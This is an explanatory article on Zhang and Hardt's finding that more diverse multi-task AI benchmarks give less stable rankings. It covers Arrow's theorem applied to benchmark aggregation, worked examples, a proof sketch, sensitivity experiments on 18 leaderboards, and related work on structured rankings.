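# Zhang and Hardt's trade-off between diversity and stability in multi-task AI benchmarks

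## What does Arrow's theorem say about ranking AI models across many tasks?

A machine learning benchmark is a test with fixed questions and a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare AI models on equal terms. A multi-task benchmark scores the models on several such tests, or tasks, and combines the results into one ranking. A typical example is HELM Lite, which a Stanford group released about a year after the original HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) came out in November 2022. Its tasks include questions about the plots of books and films, competition mathematics, US medical licensing exams and translation into English.

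The same model is seldom best on every task. In the first *HELM Lite* results, reported by Liang, Mai and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 came first overall, but Yi (34B) did best on the story questions, GPT-4 Turbo on the medical exams and Palmyra X V3 on translation. A translation company can rely on the translation results alone. But anyone who wants to know which model is better in general, or whether new models improve on old ones, needs a rule for combining the task rankings into one, and different rules can give different answers.

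Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat the choice of rule as a problem in social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into a collective decision. In their analogy, each task is a voter and each model is a candidate. Each task ranks the models by their scores on it, and the overall ranking is the election result. The analogy makes Kenneth Arrow's theorem, published in 1951, relevant to benchmarks. Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet a handful of apparently mild conditions all at once (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Arrow's Theorem*, 2014).

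### Combining scores and combining ranks

Arrow's result concerns rankings, so its bearing on a benchmark depends on what the benchmark combines. Zhang and Hardt distinguish two kinds. A cardinal benchmark combines numerical scores, usually by averaging them. If there are n tasks and s(i, t) is the score of model i on task t, then

mean score of i = [s(i, 1) + s(i, 2) + … + s(i, n)] / n

and the model with the highest mean comes first. BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, ranks models by average accuracy in this way.

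An ordinal benchmark uses only the order of the models on each task. Write r(i, t) for the place of model i on task t, with 1 as the best place. Most ordinal benchmarks in machine learning, HELM among them, then compute a mean win rate, i.e., how often a model beats another model, averaged over opponents and tasks. For m models, Zhang and Hardt define it as

w(i) = (number of pairs j, t with r(i, t) < r(j, t)) / (m × n)

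where j runs over all the models and t over all the tasks. Their divisor m counts the model itself as an opponent, one that it never beats. Dividing by m − 1 gives the more natural percentage and the same order.

If no models tie, model i beats m − r(i, t) others on task t, so w(i) equals 1 − (average place of i)/m. Ranking by mean win rate is therefore the same as ranking by average place. It is also the same as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter places lower. Colombo and colleagues proposed the Borda count for combining benchmarks in 2022, according to *Metritocracy* (2025), a paper on choosing small representative sets of metrics.

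HELM Lite ranks models by win rate instead of average score because its tasks use different metrics. It scores some tasks by exact match, others by F1 (a measure of overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer) and translation by BLEU-4. Liang and colleagues considered a plain average and found it easy to understand but dubious in meaning, since it adds unlike quantities. A win rate depends only on which model scores higher on each task, so the units don't matter. Arrow worked with rankings for a similar reason, as he saw no sense in adding one person's utility to another's. Liang and colleagues also noted a drawback of win rates, which is that a model's win rate depends on the full set of models in the comparison.

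### A reversal on five tasks

That dependence can change which model ranks first. For example, if model A beats model B on three of five tasks and loses on the other two, A leads by 3 wins to 2. Suppose a third model, C, is then added, and the order becomes A, B, C on the first three tasks and B, C, A on the other two. The wins are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks with the order A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
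| Two tasks with the order B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total wins | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now leads by 7 wins to 6, even though the order of A and B hasn't changed on any task and C loses to B on every task.

Adding C reverses the order of A and B because of where C ranks on each task. On the two tasks that favour B, C ranks between B and A, so B leads by two places instead of one. On the three tasks that favour A, C ranks below both, so A still leads by one place. Across the five tasks, A's leads add up to three places and B's to four. The mean win rate in effect treats the number of models ranked between two others as a measure of how much better one of them is, and that number depends on which other models are included.

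Zhang and Hardt's own example has nine tasks. Four tasks rank three models in the order 1, 2, 3, three tasks in the order 2, 3, 1, and two in the order 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie with win rates of 10/27, and model 3 has 7/27. Adding a fourth model changes the orders to 1, 2, 4, 3 on four tasks, 2, 4, 3, 1 on three, and 3, 1, 2, 4 on two. Model 2 now leads with 19/36. The paper prints 17/36 for model 1, but model 1 has 4 × 3 + 2 × 2 = 16 wins, so its rate is 16/36. The error does not affect the resulting order. This example breaks a tie, while the five-task case reverses a strict order.

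### The theorem and its four conditions

Zhang and Hardt's Theorem 3.1, a restatement of Arrow's theorem for benchmarks, shows that under certain conditions, any ranking rule that avoids the reversals seen with the mean win rate has some other serious fault.

Some notation is necessary. The tasks stay fixed. L is a list of models, and x and y are positions in the list, e.g., the first model and the second. As before, r(x, t) is the place of model x on task t, and R(x) is its place in the overall ranking. An ordinal benchmark works in two stages: a function g takes the list L and returns the pattern of places on all the tasks, and a function h takes that pattern and returns the overall ranking. According to the theorem, no ordinal benchmark can meet all of these conditions:

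1. Non-dictatorship. No single task settles the overall order regardless of the others. In symbols, there is no task t such that, for every L and every pair x, y, r(x, t) < r(y, t) implies R(x) < R(y).
2. Pareto efficiency. If every task places one model above another, so does the overall ranking. For every L and every pair x, y, if r(x, t) < r(y, t) for all t, then R(x) < R(y).
3. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). The overall order of two models depends only on how each task orders those two. Let L and L′ be two lists, with places r and R in the first and r′ and R′ in the second. If r(x, t) and r(y, t) stand in the same order as r′(x, t) and r′(y, t) for every task t, then R(x) and R(y) stand in the same order as R′(x) and R′(y).
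4. Universality. There are at least three tasks, and the benchmark accepts every finite list of at least three models. For every logically possible pattern P of places there is some list L with g(L) = P, and h returns an overall ranking for P.

The five-task reversal violates the third condition. Strictly, the theorem applies to lists of three or more models, and the example began with two. Adding a model D that comes last on every task fixes this. A then leads B by 8 wins to 7 without C, and B leads A by 12 to 11 with C.

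The mean win rate satisfies the first two conditions but not IIA. It is Pareto efficient because a model that finishes above y on every task beats y and everything that y beats. Pairwise majority, which places one model above another if it finishes higher on more tasks, satisfies IIA because it compares only two models at a time, but it may fail to produce a ranking. In Zhang and Hardt's nine-task example, before the fourth model is added, model 1 beats model 2 on six tasks, model 2 beats model 3 on seven, and model 3 beats model 1 on five, so the majorities form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this possibility in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the requirement that the output always be an ordering as a separate condition of Arrow's theorem, while Zhang and Hardt build it into their definition of an ordinal benchmark.

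### What varies is the list of models

The benchmark version of the theorem departs from Arrow's setting on universality. Arrow held the people and the alternatives fixed and let the preferences vary, because a society has to choose its procedure before it knows what people will want. The procedure therefore has to work for any preferences they might have.

A model's score on a test is settled once it has taken the test, whereas a voter may later change their mind about two candidates. The set of models does change over the life of a benchmark, so Zhang and Hardt let the list L vary while keeping the tasks the same. Each new list produces its own set of rankings across the tasks. In this respect, a benchmark resembles a series of elections in which the same voters rank a new slate of candidates each time.

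So x and y stand for positions in a list, which different models can fill on different occasions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar reading of Arrow, in which the alternatives are reusable labels, and calls it non-standard and unwise because it would make nonsense of some later work in social choice theory. It also grants that a theorem remains a theorem under any interpretation, so the proof still holds. But the conditions change meaning slightly. IIA now compares the first and second models of one list with the first and second models of another, and these may be four different models. This is a stronger requirement than the usual idea that adding a model should not change the order of two models already in the ranking. It is perhaps less odd than it sounds, since the function h takes only a pattern of places as input, not the identities of the models that produced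 it.

Universality here is a claim about which models could exist. Without ties, three models can finish in six different orders on one task, so there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible patterns across five tasks. For each pattern, the pool of potential models must contain three that produce it, even if the pattern has one order on one task and the exact reverse on the other four. Zhang and Hardt point out that a benchmark made of copies of a single task cannot meet this condition, because its tasks always agree. Real benchmarks may or may not meet it. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) proves that well-behaved overall rankings are possible when the task rankings have certain kinds of structure.

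### How the proof works

The proof shows that any ordinal benchmark with Pareto efficiency, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and universality has a dictator, a single task that determines the benchmark's ranking. Zhang and Hardt say their proof is largely the same as the standard one. Several inequalities in their appendix are wrong (one has z above y where it should have x above z), but the argument is sound.

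The proof of Arrow's theorem uses groups of tasks that can determine how models rank overall. A group G is decisive over an ordered pair of models (x, y) if x ranks above y overall whenever every task in G ranks x above y, regardless of how the other tasks rank them. G is weakly decisive over (x, y) if x ranks above y overall whenever every task in G ranks x above y and every task outside G ranks y above x. G is simply called decisive if it is decisive over all ordered pairs. According to *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023), Arrow introduced the notion of a decisive group and Amartya Sen introduced the weaker one, which he called almost decisive.

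Under IIA, a single case is enough to establish weak decisiveness. Suppose that in one list G places x above y, all the other tasks place y above x, and x finishes above y overall. Then x must finish above y in every list where the tasks divide the same way over x and y.

The first step is to prove the expansion lemma, that a group of tasks weakly decisive over one pair of models is decisive over all pairs. Let G be weakly decisive over (x, y), and let z be a third model. We need to show that x finishes above z overall in any list where every task in G places x above z.

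- By universality there is another list in which the tasks in G have the order x, y, z, and the tasks outside G place y above both x and z while keeping x and z in whatever order they had before.
- In this second list x finishes above y, because G is weakly decisive over (x, y).
- Every task places y above z, so by Pareto efficiency y finishes above z.
- The overall result is a ranking, so x finishes above z.
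- Each task orders x and z as it did in the first list, so by IIA x finishes above z there too.

G is therefore decisive over (x, z). A symmetric argument shows that it is also decisive over (z, y). If the tasks in G rank the models in the order z, x, y, and the other tasks rank both z and y above x, then the aggregate ranking places z above x by Pareto efficiency and x above y by weak decisiveness, so it places z above y. Repeating these two steps, each of which replaces one model in the pair, shows that G is decisive over every ordered pair of models.

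The second step, the contraction lemma, shows that a decisive group of two or more tasks always contains a smaller decisive group. Split the decisive group G into two non-empty parts, G₁ and G₂. By universality there is a list with the following orders:

- x, y, z on the tasks in G₁
- z, x, y on the tasks in G₂
- y, z, x on all the other tasks

This is Condorcet's circular pattern again. Every task in G ranks x above y, so x finishes above y overall. If x also finishes above z, then G₁ is weakly decisive over (x, z), because every task outside G₁ ranks z above x. If x does not finish above z, then z finishes level with x or higher, and therefore above y. G₂ is then weakly decisive over (z, y), because every task outside G₂ ranks y above z. In either case, the expansion lemma makes the weakly decisive part of G fully decisive.

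The group of all tasks is decisive by Pareto efficiency. Applying the contraction lemma repeatedly yields smaller decisive groups until only one task remains. That task is a dictator, which contradicts non-dictatorship.

These steps don't depend on the voters being tasks. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (Miku, 2022) uses the same two lemmas to prove the theorem for a society of individuals. The proof does need a third model, because both lemmas use a z. With only two models, a simple majority of tasks meets the conditions. The universality condition requires at least three tasks, but the proof needs only two, because the contraction step still works when no tasks remain outside G.

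### The limits of the result

Arrow's theorem is about whether a ranking rule can meet certain conditions, and it doesn't measure how far a rule falls short. A rule breaks IIA if it does so on even one pair of lists. A benchmark therefore fails the condition if one rare combination of models would swap the last two places, and also if every new entrant reshuffles the top ten. Zhang and Hardt note that Arrow's result is not quantitative and give this as a reason for measuring instability directly.

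Diversity is Zhang and Hardt's measure of how much the tasks in a benchmark disagree. It is computed from the models that the benchmark has actually ranked, whereas universality, a condition of Arrow's theorem, concerns the patterns that could arise from all possible lists of models. Diversity is not part of the theorem, and the proof does not imply that a more diverse benchmark must be less stable. Zhang and Hardt present that relationship as an empirical finding inspired by the theorem.

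Cardinal benchmarks also fall outside Arrow's theorem, as Zhang and Hardt state. The reversal on five tasks cannot happen under a plain average of fixed scores, because adding a model doesn't change the other models' means. But the order of two models by average can change even when their order on each task does not. Suppose that A scores 90 and 50 on two tasks and B scores 80 and 55. A leads on average, 70 to 67.5. If A's first score were 82, A would still win the first task and lose the second, but B would lead on average, 67.5 to 66. An average depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which depends on the scale and difficulty of each task. Zhang and Hardt raise this worry, noting that a task with an unusual scale can dominate the mean and that averaging rewards progress on easy tasks more than progress on hard ones. These arguments are about whether scores from different tasks are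 comparable, and they don't depend on Arrow's theorem.

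## How did Zhang and Hardt measure the trade-off, and what did they find?

Zhang and Hardt measured instability as sensitivity, the largest change in the overall ranking that irrelevant changes can cause. They computed it from existing leaderboard scores and compared it with diversity, their measure of disagreement between tasks. Across 18 benchmarks, the more diverse ones tended to be more sensitive.

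### Diversity

The diversity measure is one minus Kendall's coefficient of concordance, a standard statistic for how far several judges agree when they rank the same items. It starts from the sum of each model's places across the tasks. If the tasks agree, these sums are far apart, because one model collects all the first places and another all the last ones. If the tasks disagree, the sums bunch together. For n tasks and m models, write S(i) for the rank sum of model i and S̄ for the mean of the rank sums. Then

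diversity = 1 − 12 × [(S(1) − S̄)² + … + (S(m) − S̄)²] / [n² × (m³ − m)]

In the earlier example, three tasks had the order A, B, C and two had the order B, C, A. The rank sums are 9 for A, 8 for B and 13 for C, with a mean of 10. The squared deviations are 1, 4 and 9, which add up to 14. The fraction is therefore 12 × 14 / (25 × 24) = 0.28, and diversity is 0.72. (Zhang and Hardt call their measure W, a letter that statisticians normally use for the concordance itself, so their scale runs the other way.)

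Zhang and Hardt have no practical way to check universality directly, the condition that every pattern of task rankings can occur, so they use diversity as a stand-in. But a benchmark can be diverse without being universal. For example, three tasks that rank three models in Condorcet's circular pattern have a diversity of exactly 1, but if no other models exist, the three tasks can never produce the same ranking.

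The number of tasks also affects the measure. *Two effect sizes*, a reference page on the CBU statistics Wiki from a Cambridge research unit, gives the average rank correlation between pairs of n rankings as (nW − 1)/(n − 1), where W is their concordance. Random rankings have an expected correlation of zero, so their expected concordance is 1/n and their expected diversity is 1 − 1/n, or 0.67 for three tasks, 0.83 for six and 0.98 for sixty. A diversity of 0.8 therefore means almost no agreement between the tasks' rankings on a benchmark with six tasks, but some agreement on one with sixty.

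### Two ways to compare rankings

To measure sensitivity, Zhang and Hardt compare two rankings of the same models. They mainly use a rank distance, τ, which is the share of model pairs whose order differs between the rankings. It is 0 for identical rankings and 1 for exactly opposite ones.

They also report the maximum rank change (MRC), which is the largest number of places that any model moves, divided by the number of models minus one. A single unusual model can make MRC high even when τ is low. If the first of 100 models drops to last place and the others keep their order, MRC is 1, but τ is 0.02 because only 99 of the 4,950 pairs have changed order.

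### Label noise as a change of weights

For cardinal benchmarks, the irrelevant change is label noise, which means replacing the correct answers to some of a task's questions with random ones. Suppose a share α of the labels stays as it was. On the remaining questions every model scores at chance level p, however good it is. A score of s on the task becomes

αs + (1 − α)p

As long as α is above zero, this doesn't change the order of the models on the task, but it can change their overall order. Suppose the chance score is 50 on each of two tasks, model A scores 90 and 60, and model B scores 80 and 65. A leads on average by 75 to 72.5. If 40% of the first task's labels remain, A's score on it falls to 66 and B's to 62. B now leads on average by 63.5 to 63, although the order on each task is unchanged.

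The chance term (1 − α)p is the same for both models, so it cancels when we compare them. A's lead on the first task shrinks from 10 points to 4, which is less than B's lead of 5 on the second. Adding noise to a task therefore has the same effect on the ranking as reducing the task's weight. Zhang and Hardt define sensitivity for cardinal benchmarks as the largest rank distance that any choice of α for each task can produce, subject to a lower limit on α.

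In the main experiments, that limit is 0.01, or lower if the spread of scores on one task is less than a hundredth of the spread on another. One task can then have a hundred times the weight of the others, which on a benchmark with few tasks comes close to ranking the models by that task alone. It is debatable whether so large a change is irrelevant, because it preserves the order of the models on every task but changes the size of the gaps between their scores, which an average takes into account.

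The formula calculates the expected score after the noise from the original scores alone, so Zhang and Hardt didn't have to corrupt any labels. On a real test of 1,000 questions, keeping 1% of the labels would leave ten informative questions, and chance alone could reorder the models.

### Adding models

Label noise doesn't affect an ordinal benchmark as long as the order of models on each task stays the same. For these benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt instead make a different irrelevant change: they add other models, as in the case where C reversed the order of A and B. They first rank the top 20% of models on a leaderboard by their win rates against each other alone. Then they choose which of the remaining 80% to add so as to change that order as much as possible. They measure only the change in the order of the original top models.

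They chose the top 20% because most people care mainly about the best models. A sensitivity of zero would therefore not prove that the benchmark satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), because the order might still change among lower-ranked models or when someone adds a future model.

### Searching for the worst case

Both definitions require finding the maximum over a very large number of possibilities. HELM's leaderboard had 67 models, so about 54 remain outside the top group, and there are about 18 quadrillion ways to choose which of them to add. Instead of checking every possibility, Zhang and Hardt used gradient descent, a method that improves a solution through many small adjustments. It requires a quantity that changes smoothly, but a ranking stays the same until two models swap places.

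They therefore replaced the rank distance with a smoother target. For every pair in which model x originally ranks above model y, the loss is x's lead over y in the altered average. Reducing the loss narrows these leads, and once y overtakes x, the pair adds nothing to the loss. The weights must add up to one during the search, or the algorithm could remove every lead by setting them all to zero. After 1,000 steps, Zhang and Hardt rescaled the weights so that the largest was one, then computed the rank distance.

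For ordinal benchmarks, the search gives each additional model a probability of inclusion. At each step, it draws a random set of models using these probabilities, computes the win rates, and adjusts the probabilities to narrow the original leads. At the end, it adds every model whose probability is above one half.

The results are lower bounds on the largest possible change. The weights or models that the search found do produce the reported change, but it may have missed others that produce a larger one. The paper's ordinal search ran for 100 steps, while the default in benchbench, the authors' published code, is 1,000. The approximation wasn't strictly necessary for the image benchmarks with 26 models, because the roughly 21 models outside the top group allow about two million combinations, which a computer could check one by one.

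### The benchmarks

Zhang and Hardt applied these measures to seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Subject | Tasks | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cardinal** | | | |
| GLUE | Language understanding | 9 | 87 |
| SuperGLUE | Harder language understanding | 8 | 28 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult tasks from BIG-bench | 27 | 107 |
| MTEB | Numerical representations of text | 56 | 83 |
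| OpenLLM | Reasoning, knowledge and truthfulness | 6 | 100 |
| MMLU | Academic subjects | 57 | 100 |
| VTAB | Image classification | 19 | 16 |
| **Ordinal** | | | |
| BigCode | Code in three programming languages | 3 | 41 |
| HELM (three benchmarks) | Accuracy, fairness and robustness of language models | 14–16 | 67 |
| HEIM (seven benchmarks) | Image generation | 7–60 | 26 |

They added two artificial benchmarks as reference points. Constant consists of 100 copies of one task, so its diversity is zero. Random has 100 tasks with random scores.

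A third comparison used ImageNet, an image classification test that normally counts as a single task. Zhang and Hardt divided its 1,000 classes at random into 20 tasks and tested 112 models on them. ImageNet's sensitivity was only slightly above Constant's. This is evidence that neither a large number of tasks nor the low limit on α is enough to make a benchmark unstable. But the 20 tasks ranked the models in much the same way because they were random parts of the same test. ImageNet is therefore more a check on the method than a typical multi-task benchmark.

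These scores are based on the leaderboards as they stood when the paper appeared in 2024. The top group on HELM still included GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Both measures depend on the list of models, so the values would change with newer models even if the tasks stayed the same.

### Results on cardinal benchmarks

Zhang and Hardt give detailed figures for three of the seven. The last column converts MRC into places.

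| Benchmark | Diversity | Pairs reversed (τ) | MRC | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM | 0.82 | 54% | 0.86 | 85 places out of a possible 99 |
| GLUE | 0.16 | 11% | 0.72 | 62 out of 86 |
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 12% | 0.33 | 9 out of 27 |

The worst reweighting of OpenLLM reverses slightly more than half the pairs of models, whereas shuffling the models at random would reverse half on average. OpenLLM's diversity is also almost the 0.83 that six random rankings would give, and it implies an average correlation of only about 0.02 between the tasks.

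Zhang and Hardt attribute the figure for OpenLLM to its tasks being more mixed than GLUE's and to almost anyone being able to submit a model, which made the field noisier. Their selection of models probably contributes too, because they kept only the 100 with the best averages out of thousands of entries. A model that is weak on one task has to be strong on another to make that list, so the tasks will agree less within the top 100 than across the whole field. The figure therefore doesn't show that OpenLLM's six tasks measure unrelated abilities.

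GLUE and SuperGLUE have similar diversity, and the search reversed a similar share of pairs on each. But at least one model can move 62 places on GLUE, while none moved more than nine in the altered SuperGLUE ranking. GLUE has three times as many models, which explains part of the difference, though MRC already adjusts for the length of the list. A few models with very uneven scores could also explain it, because MRC measures only the largest move.

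These are worst cases, with weights chosen to change the rankings as much as possible, and Zhang and Hardt do not report the effect of a typical change. Under a tighter limit, where every task keeps at least 10% of its labels, MRC still ranges from 0.18 to 0.71 across the seven benchmarks. If every task on OpenLLM keeps at least half its labels, the worst case reverses 13% of model pairs and moves one model about 45 places.

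The last result is perhaps the most informative, because no task in it has more than twice the weight of any other, and benchmark designers could easily disagree by that much. But a move of 45 places may correspond to a small difference in average score, because the rank measures ignore how close the models' scores are.

### Results on ordinal benchmarks

More than half of the eleven ordinal benchmarks had an MRC of at least 0.5. Most of these benchmarks have very few top models, so an MRC that high can mean a move of only a few places. The top 20% of HEIM's 26 models is about five, and an MRC of 0.5 among five models is a move of two places. On HEIM's automated measure of aesthetics, which had an MRC of 0.5 and a rank distance of 0.4, four of the ten pairs of top models changed order. On HELM, which has about 13 top models, an MRC of 0.5 would be a move of six places.

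Short lists also make MRC a coarse measure. With five models and no ties, the smallest possible change is 0.25, which happens when two neighbours swap places. These are again worst cases, because the search picks added models to disrupt the ranking. Companies don't release models to rearrange the top five on HEIM, so the ordinary growth of a leaderboard may have much less effect. But a two-place move can change which model comes first, which is the main result for many readers of a leaderboard.

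Zhang and Hardt also tested how few tasks are enough to reproduce each benchmark's overall ranking. For each size from one to six tasks, they drew 1,000 random subsets and kept the one whose ranking came closest to the overall ranking. OpenLLM, the most diverse of the real cardinal benchmarks, and HEIM's automated measure of image quality, the most diverse of the real ordinal ones, needed the most tasks. VTAB and HEIM's human ratings of quality needed fewer, which suggests that some of their tasks are redundant. Zhang and Hardt acknowledge that the total number of tasks skews the comparison, since a benchmark with three tasks never needs more than three, however diverse it is.

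### How strong is the correlation?

The main evidence for a trade-off is the correlation between diversity and sensitivity across benchmarks.

| | Rank distance (τ) | MRC |
|---|---|---|
| Cardinal benchmarks | 0.96 | 0.77 |
| Ordinal benchmarks | 0.61 | 0.50 |

Some correlation between diversity and sensitivity follows from the definitions. If one model beats another on every task, no reweighting can put it behind, and neither can adding models to a ranking by mean win rate. Two models can change places only if their order differs between tasks. A benchmark whose tasks all rank the models the same way must therefore have zero sensitivity, which is why Constant is at the bottom of both scales. The experiments show how far real rankings move when the order differs between tasks.

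For cardinal benchmarks, the relationship with rank distance is very close, but it is based on few points. Zhang and Hardt fitted their lines to both the real and the artificial benchmarks, and they don't say whether the correlations also include both. If the correlations do, Constant and Random will have raised them, because these two artificial benchmarks were designed to lie at opposite ends of the diversity scale. The correlation among the real benchmarks alone could be noticeably weaker.

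The evidence for ordinal benchmarks is much less reliable. A correlation of 0.50 is below the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, which is about 0.60 for 11 points and 0.55 for 13. The points are not independent either, since ten of the eleven benchmarks come from two projects, HELM and HEIM, and the benchmarks within each project rank the same models. Some scores were also missing, and because measuring diversity requires a full ranking on every task, Zhang and Hardt filled the gaps with estimates based on similar models. They suggest that errors in these estimates may explain why the correlations are lower than for cardinal benchmarks.

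The number of tasks also varies, from three on BigCode to 60 on HEIM's automated measure of aesthetics, which makes the comparison less clear. Two benchmarks can have the same average correlation between tasks but different diversity scores.

In their introduction, Zhang and Hardt make the stronger claim that every existing benchmark does no better than a straight line between Constant and Random. In their results section, they say only that the real cardinal benchmarks are roughly comparable with such a line. The stronger claim cannot be right for ordinal benchmarks. Random is an outlier there, well above the fitted line, because the search could choose from 990 additional models to disturb a top ten. The line from Constant to Random is therefore steeper than the fitted one, so at least one real benchmark must fall below it and be less sensitive, given its diversity, than the claim allows.

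Zhang and Hardt compared existing benchmarks that differ in both models and tasks, so the comparison also can't separate the effect of the tasks from that of the models. A noisy set of models can raise both measures at once, as they suggest happened on OpenLLM. A more direct test would keep the models fixed, add or remove tasks, and track how both measures change.

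## Is the trade-off unavoidable, or does it depend on how results are combined?

Zhang and Hardt describe the trade-off as inherent. If diversity is treated as a stand-in for universality, Arrow's theorem suggests that a more diverse benchmark should be less stable and that designers can gain stability only by giving up diversity.

The claim that the trade-off is unavoidable goes further than the evidence. Real benchmarks may lack universality, in which case the theorem may not apply to them. The experiments covered only the plain average and the mean win rate, and other ways of combining results may behave differently.

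### What follows from the definitions alone

If every task ranks the models in the same order, neither reweighting nor adding models can change that order. With averages, if A leads B overall but ranks below B on even one task, enough label noise on the other tasks will put B ahead. Without a lower limit on the share of labels that remain, noise can therefore reverse exactly those pairs whose order on some task differs from their overall order. It usually can't reverse all of them at once, because the same weights apply to every pair.

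The definitions also imply a minimum sensitivity for averages. Heavy noise on every task but one makes the overall ranking match the ranking on the remaining task. If two tasks order 60% of model pairs differently, the original overall ranking must differ from at least one of them on at least 30% of pairs, and noise can turn it into that task's ranking. So if the noise can be as heavy as necessary, the sensitivity of an average is at least half the rank distance between its two most different tasks. Some trade-off therefore follows from the definitions when results are averaged.

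The link is weaker for the mean win rate. Adding a model helps B against A only if the new model ranks between them on more tasks where B beats A than tasks where A beats B, and there may be no such model. Zhang and Hardt infer from the instability of their artificial Random benchmark that real leaderboards could become less stable as they grow. That is plausible for the worst case, since a larger pool contains more combinations of models, but we can infer little from it about the effect of a typical new model.

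The size of the effect is an empirical question. In *Quantitative Relaxations of Arrow's Axioms*, Sana, Wells and colleagues (2025) measure something closer to a typical change. They remove the candidates in an election one at a time and calculate the average share of the remaining pairs that change order. Across 1,070 Scottish local elections, the Borda count, which gives the same order as the mean win rate, was most often the most stable of five voting rules. In one ward with five candidates, it scored 0.93, which means that two of the 30 comparisons across the five removals were reversed. The single transferable vote, which Scotland uses, scored 0.73, or eight reversals. Elections have far more voters than benchmarks have tasks, so these figures don't apply directly to benchmarks. But they show that a rule can violate independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) and still be fairly stable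 in practice.

### Does universality hold?

In *Beyond Arrow*, Polina Gordienko and colleagues argue that universality is not a reasonable assumption for benchmarks, because measurements of AI models follow systematic patterns. For example, a larger model may be more accurate but slower, so some combinations of rankings will rarely or never occur. They conclude that Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly to a benchmark where those combinations never arise.

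Whether the theorem applies depends on which models count as possible. A developer could make any model answer wrongly on selected tasks. If such contrived models count, a benchmark with distinct tasks can produce almost any pattern of rankings, and the theorem applies. If only models that someone would seriously build count, universality probably fails. Zhang and Hardt's definition covers every potential model the benchmark could evaluate, which seems to include the contrived ones.

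Diversity can't settle this, because it describes one observed pool of models. Zhang and Hardt write that universality holds when diversity is 1, but Condorcet's circular pattern, described earlier, is a counterexample. Low diversity can also mislead, since tasks may rank all the models released so far in the same order but place the next one differently.

The impossibility can hold even when universality fails. The proof of Arrow's theorem considers three models at a time, so it still works if any three models can finish in every possible pattern across the tasks, even if most patterns over the whole leaderboard never occur. A benchmark can escape the theorem only if some of these three-model patterns cannot occur.

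### Rankings with enough structure

Gordienko and colleagues study three kinds of structure that guarantee a consistent ranking under pairwise majority. In their main analysis, the voters are metrics such as accuracy, speed and output length, rather than tasks. Each metric ranks the models on one subject at a time.

- Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed along a line so that each metric has one favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. With three models, this means that one of them is never last.
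- Rankings are group-separable if every set of three or more models can be split into two groups that no metric mixes. One metric may place all the large models above the small ones, and another may do the reverse. With three models, one of them is never in the middle.
- Rankings are in near-consensus if any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

The guarantee for the first two requires an odd number of metrics. For single-peaked rankings, the metrics can be ordered by where their top-ranked models fall on the line. The middle metric's top-ranked model beats any model to its right, because a majority of metrics, made up of the middle one and all those further left, rank it higher. The same argument applies to models on its left, so it beats all the others. Removing it leaves the rankings single-peaked, and repeating the step produces a full ranking without cycles.

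Gordienko and colleagues give an example from Human Aging, one of the 57 subjects in MMLU. Less time and shorter output count as better.

| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0613 | 83.4% | 0.406 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4-1106-Preview | 85.7% | 0.472 | 1.027 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.2% | 0.380 | 1.013 |

A different model ranks first on each metric, but GPT-4-0613 is never last, so the rankings are single-peaked. GPT-4-0613 ranks first overall because it beats each of the other two models on two of the three metrics. GPT-3.5 Turbo ranks second because it beats GPT-4-1106-Preview on time and length.

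These three rankings have a diversity of 0.89 by Zhang and Hardt's formula, well above the 0.67 expected from three random ones. So rankings can disagree strongly and still combine into one that satisfies IIA, if the disagreement has the right structure. But the most accurate model comes last, partly because of differences of less than 3% in output length. Pairwise majority ignores the size of such differences, so a consistent ranking may still be a poor guide to which model is better.

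### How often does pairwise majority work?

Using results from HELM, Gordienko and colleagues tested every combination of 83 sets of models, 42 sets of metrics and the 57 subjects. Pairwise majority was transitive, meaning free of contradictions such as cycles, in 93.65% of the 198,702 cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings with the same numbers of models and metrics. These overall percentages depend strongly on the number of models.

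| Models | Metrics | Transitive on HELM's MMLU results | Transitive for random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 98.3% | 94.4% |
| 5 | 3 | 94.0% | 67.6% |
| 9 | 3 | 80.0% | 14.2% |
| 9 | 4 | 58.5% | 0.03% |

Real results have much more structure than chance would produce, and the gap grows with the number of models. However, 78 of the 83 sets of models had only three to five models, while leaderboards often have dozens. The choice of metrics also made transitive results more likely. Four of the six metrics were versions of exact-match accuracy that differ only in how they treat extra text and formatting, and 38 of the 42 metric sets included at least two of them. When one accuracy metric was combined with both efficiency metrics, the share of transitive cases fell to 80.84%.

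In a regression analysis, all three kinds of structure were more common when the metrics agreed more, and less common when the set included an efficiency metric or more models. This resembles Zhang and Hardt's trade-off, because diversity makes a stable ranking harder to get. But diversity doesn't rule out a stable ranking. In 760 cases, each of three metrics ranked a different model first, and about a third of these cases still satisfied at least one of the three conditions.

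In the same paper, some choice of three metrics and three models produced a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. On Formal Logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. The search covered 20 combinations of metrics and up to about 1,500 trios of models per subject, so finding one cycle doesn't mean that cycles are frequent. But even one cycle prevents a complete ranking of all the models by pairwise majority.

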